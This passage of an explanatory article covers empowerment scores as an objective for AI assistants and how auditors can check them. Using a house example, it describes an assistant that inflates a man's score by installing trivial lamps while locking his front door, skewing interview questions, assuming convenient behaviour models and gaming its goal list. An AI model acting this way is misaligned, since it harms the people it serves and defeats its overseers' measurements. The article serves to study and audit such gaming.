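This prevents anyone from tampering with the list, but it brings back the original problem. In the hall with three steps, the switches allow 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 continuations, including unfinished ones. The unlocked doors allow 1 + 5 + 9 + 13 = 28, if a person who enters a room stays there until time runs out. The switches score 9.19 bits and the doors 4.81 bits, so the assistant locks the doors. The 2025 version had already warned that goals made of single final states are too specific for complex environments and behave badly when someone refines the model of the world. Simply distinguishing lamp patterns in the model would add new goals.

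People could also state their own goals, but an assistant that interviews them can influence their answers. If it asks twenty questions about lighting and one about family, their list of goals will include many about lighting, even if every answer is sincere.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a more promising compromise, in which the assistant forms beliefs about the person's goals and replaces the plain sum with an average weighted by those beliefs. Suppose 99% of the weight falls equally on the man's eight coarse goals, and the other 1% is spread over the 8,192 fine ones. Installing ten lamps then raises his score by only 0.014 bits, while locking the door lowers it by 1 bit. If 99% of the weight falls on the fine goals instead, the lamps raise his score by 6.5 bits and easily make up for the locked door.

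Weights can therefore limit the effect of trivial goals even when the list contains thousands of them. But the assistant must then judge what the person wants, and it may learn the weights from behavior it has shaped. For example, if it asks the man every morning to choose a color for the kitchen, it will gather a lot of evidence that he has goals about colors.

The assistant can also inflate the score through its model of the person's behavior. In the fifty-option menu example, the man had 2.08 bits of power when β was 3. If the assistant's model assumes a β of 6, his score rises to 5.31 bits, although he still picks the wrong option about seven times in ten. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and goal sets, and they call for independent teams to attack the whole approach before anyone relies on it.

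Ruiz-Serra and colleagues announce a companion manuscript on how an assistant that maximizes capability can game the choice of its own goal family, and on a design change to prevent this. The manuscript doesn't appear to be public yet. An obvious precaution is to fix the list of goals before the assistant starts work and prevent it from editing the list afterwards. The assistant could then no longer add goals about lamps, but it could still exploit any already on the list. A fixed list would also leave out whatever the man comes to want later, unless someone other than the assistant updates it.

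## How could inflated empowerment be detected?

An auditor can use categories that would fail as a training objective. An assistant rewarded for a score that leaves out lamps could install fans instead. If the auditor only reads the score and nobody trains the assistant on it, the assistant has no incentive to work around it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have published a check of this kind that uses logs of what people tried to do and what happened. Other groups have published tests that rate conversations. An auditor could also use the formula for empowerment to break the score down by variable, but nobody appears to have published this as an audit of assistants.

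### Breaking the score down by variable

The auditor calculates a person's empowerment, then recalculates it while ignoring one group of variables. In the house with ten lamps and a locked front door, the man has 12 bits of empowerment. If the auditor treats all the lamp patterns as the same, 2 bits remain. The auditor can repeat both calculations for the house before the assistant changed it to see what the man gained and lost.

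| What the auditor counts | Before (bits) | After (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 | 12 |
| Everything except the lamps | 3 | 2 |
| Only the lamps | 0 | 10 |

The auditor can score the man's control over each of the house's 13 yes-or-no variables (ten lamps, the clinic, the medicine and the call) separately, without first deciding that lamps are trivial. His control over each lamp rises from 0 bits to 1, and his control over the clinic falls from 1 bit to 0. The man can then say whether he wanted that exchange, which is much easier than listing every goal he might ever have.

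Instead of ignoring the lamps, the auditor can freeze them, so that the switches do nothing. Both methods give the same answer if nothing else depends on the lamps. But suppose the telephone is at the end of a dark hall, and the man can reach it only with the hall lamp on. If the auditor ignores the lamp patterns, the call still counts, because the man can turn on the lamp and then make the call. If the auditor freezes the lamps off, the man can't make the call, and his score drops from 2 bits to 1. The auditor can tell from the difference that the man needs at least one lamp for something else.

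Parts of this method already exist in published work. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses a matrix to select which parts of the future state count, so an auditor could repeat its calculation with a different selection. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, switches features of a small simulated world on and off and recalculates empowerment each time. In one comparison, an agent moves left or right around a ring, and the feature makes the effect of each move depend on its timing. The agent's median empowerment over one step is 1.05 bits with or without the feature, but over two steps it is 1.66 bits with the feature and 1.12 without. An auditor who looked only one step ahead would miss the difference, so the breakdown needs several horizons.

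### Why the parts don't add up

In the man's house each group has its own controls, so 2 bits and 10 bits add up to 12. The bits don't add up this way when the person has to choose which group to act on. Suppose the doors and the switches in the hall all work, and the person has one step. They can enter one of four rooms, flip one of seven switches or wait, which makes 12 possible results, or 3.58 bits. Counting only the rooms gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and counting only the switches gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. These add up to 5.32 bits, more than the actual 3.58, because the person can't enter a room and flip a switch in the same step.

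Subtraction, by contrast, undercounts what the groups contribute. Leaving out the switches lowers the total by 1.26 bits, and leaving out the rooms lowers it by 0.58 bits. Together, these drops account for only about half the total. The auditor should therefore report both each group's score alone and how much the total falls without that group.

The two numbers can differ. Suppose a button opens a door and also turns on an indicator light. The total is 1 bit, and it stays at 1 bit if the auditor leaves out either the door or the light. An assistant that added a light to every useful control would make each of those controls look dispensable. It could then disconnect the door without lowering the total, but the door's own score would fall from 1 bit to 0.

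A shared power budget can also hide a useful control. In the earlier example, the stiff lever gets no power when it shares the budget with two trivial dials, so it adds nothing to the total, but it has a positive score when measured alone. The auditor must find the best mix of actions again for each group of controls, because the best mix for the dials would give the lever a score of 0.

### Checking that the control exists

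A breakdown is useless if the auditor credits the person with control they don't have. Tsiokos publishes two checks for this error. In one, a system keeps changing but offers only a single action, so its empowerment must be 0 at every horizon. In the other, an outside schedule determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect. The correct score is again 0, but a model that counts the schedule as the agent's choice gives 1 bit.

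The same mistake could easily occur in a house if a log records that the hall lamp came on but not whether the man, a timer or the assistant switched it on. The auditor may then credit the man even when the timer or the assistant did it. Tsiokos's checks use tiny simulated systems and are part of a much broader theory of what agents are, but an auditor can use them without accepting the theory.

Neither check detects errors caused by too little data, such as the 16 dead buttons that seemed to give 4 bits because the thermometer drifted between presses. A standard remedy is to pair the presses with the readings at random and recalculate. The shuffled data would also give 4 bits, so the original score is not evidence of control.

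### The satisfaction floor

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' check uses goals instead of variables. The auditor divides a log into episodes, in each of which the person pursues one of N goals, and calculates two averages:

- Efficacy, P̄, is how often the person attains the goal they are pursuing.
- Specificity, K̄, is how many goals on the list come true in an average episode, whether or not the person wanted them. A lower number means a more specific result.

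For a goal picked at random from the list, K̄/N is the chance that an episode satisfies it. The satisfaction floor compares the person's success rate with this chance rate:

goal revelation ≥ d(P̄ ‖ K̄/N)

d(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of d is 0 when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The proof keeps only whether each episode satisfied the goal. Discarding the rest can lose information about the goal but can't add any, so the result is a lower bound on goal revelation. Empowerment is never lower than goal revelation, so the result is a lower bound on empowerment too.

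With four goals, an efficacy of 0.9 and a specificity of 1, the chance rate is ¼, and the floor is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.75) ≈ 1.66 − 0.29 = 1.37 bits

| Case | Goals | Efficacy | Specificity | Floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall with the doors unlocked | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Right goal nine times in ten | 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.37 |
| Hall with the switches on | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always one wrong goal | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
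| Locked room where every brightness goal is already met | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 0 |

The switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment, but the floor is 0 because no episode satisfies any goal. A large gap between the two numbers suggests inflation but doesn't prove it. The unlocked doors also leave a gap of 1.70 bits, and that gap is real freedom.

The last row is the bright room from the previous section, where someone who could change nothing had 10 bits of individual power. The floor is 0 because every goal comes true whatever the person wants, so their success is no better than chance.

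An interface that always delivers a wrong goal scores 0.42 bits, about the same as one that delivers the right goal 61% of the time. With only two goals, an interface that is always wrong would score a full bit, as much as one that is always right. As with the scrambled interface, wrong results can still reveal what the person wanted. The auditor should therefore check efficacy first. If it is below K̄/N, the person does worse than chance, and a higher floor means they get what they want less often.

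The floor also depends on the list of goals. With the eight coarse goals for the man's house, locking the door cuts his efficacy from 1 to 0.5 and the floor from 3 bits to 0.60 bits. The lamps make no difference. With the 8,192 fine goals that include lamp patterns, the same changes raise the floor from almost 0 to 5.5 bits. Both calculations use the formula's assumption that he pursues every goal on the list equally often.

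### What the floor needs from the logs

The auditor needs to know which goals each episode satisfied and which one the person was pursuing. Software can label the satisfied goals automatically if the goals have precise definitions, such as "the man reached the clinic before noon". Both statistics are averages, so they become more accurate with more episodes. With 400 independent episodes, an efficacy of 0.9 has a margin of error of about 0.03, which puts the floor in the four-goal example between 1.24 and 1.52 bits.

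The person's goal is harder to find out. If an auditor infers it from the result, efficacy will be high by construction. For example, the auditor would conclude from a red kitchen that the man wanted red, even if the assistant picked the color.

People also stop pursuing goals they can't attain. After a few weeks behind a locked door, the man may no longer set out for the clinic. The logs then contain only goals he can still attain, so his efficacy returns to 1. If the auditor keeps eight goals on the list, the formula gives 3 bits again, the same as before the door was locked. The formula no longer applies because he doesn't pursue all eight goals equally often, but the auditor will notice this only by also tracking which goals disappear from the logs.

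Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the floor a monitor, not a training signal, because they argue that rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. An assistant trained to raise the floor could steer people towards easy goals or influence how the auditor labels their goals. When there are only two goals, it could even earn the maximum by always delivering the wrong one.

### Rating assistants in conversation

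Researchers have also evaluated assistants by rating the assistants' responses. These ratings can show whether an assistant leaves decisions to the user, but they can't show whether a particular empowerment score is inflated, because they don't measure channel capacity.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviors. For each behavior, one model wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users and scored their quality. The researchers then narrowed these to a varied set of 500. Another model graded each reply, starting from 10 points and deducting for specific faults.

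| Behavior | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects a user's unusual values | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out an error the user didn't ask about | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
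| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The value manipulation test bears directly on who decides what is trivial. Its users care about something odd, such as palindromes, and must choose between that and an ordinary benefit such as money. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this test, averaging 25.1%. An assistant that steers people back to conventional goals might also dismiss as trivial the lamp the man leaves in his window.

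The grades are rough. On a sample of 900 replies, the grading model's scores agreed moderately with the average of 468 human raters (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual raters' scores agreed less with the average of the other raters (0.32). Each test also covers only one message and one reply.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025 on Anthropic's Claude.ai. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. An example of distorted actions is a user letting the assistant make many personal decisions and sending the messages it writes.

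Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind reached about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but stayed below 1% in software development. Signs that distortion had happened were found in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Sharma and colleagues consider these likely to be underestimates, because people who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to say so. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can mean rating a "moderate" case as "severe".

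Both evaluations could catch an assistant that takes over important decisions and leaves people the minor ones, if it does so in conversation. An assistant that told the man whether to sell his house, then asked him to choose a color for the kitchen, would lose points for not leaving the important decision to him. *HumanAgencyBench* also deducts 4 of the 10 points for clarifying questions that miss the most important unknown, so trivial questions score lower.

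Neither evaluation would detect a locked front door, a blocked telephone call or a form whose answers change nothing, because a transcript doesn't show what the assistant does to the house. Sharma and colleagues also define disempowerment by "outcomes, not capacities". By this definition, a man who knows he is locked in and acts on his own values within those limits isn't disempowered, however few options he has left.

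Asking users whether they are satisfied isn't a reliable way to detect inflated empowerment. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average. They also approved more often of conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

Multi-turn tests can catch patterns that a single reply doesn't show, such as repeated encouragement to depend on the assistant. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations with ten models and scored them on 809 measures. The models showed desirable behavior in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided harmful behavior in only 53.1%. The automated judge matched the majority view of human experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed. However, six-turn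 conversations with simulated users can't show what happens to real people over months.

*ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes measuring that directly by comparing people with a baseline to see whether repeated help leaves them more or less able to act without the assistant. For the man in the house, an auditor could record before installation whether he can get to the clinic, then test him again a year later. The auditor would have to run the later test with the assistant both on and off, because a door it keeps locked might open as soon as it is switched off.
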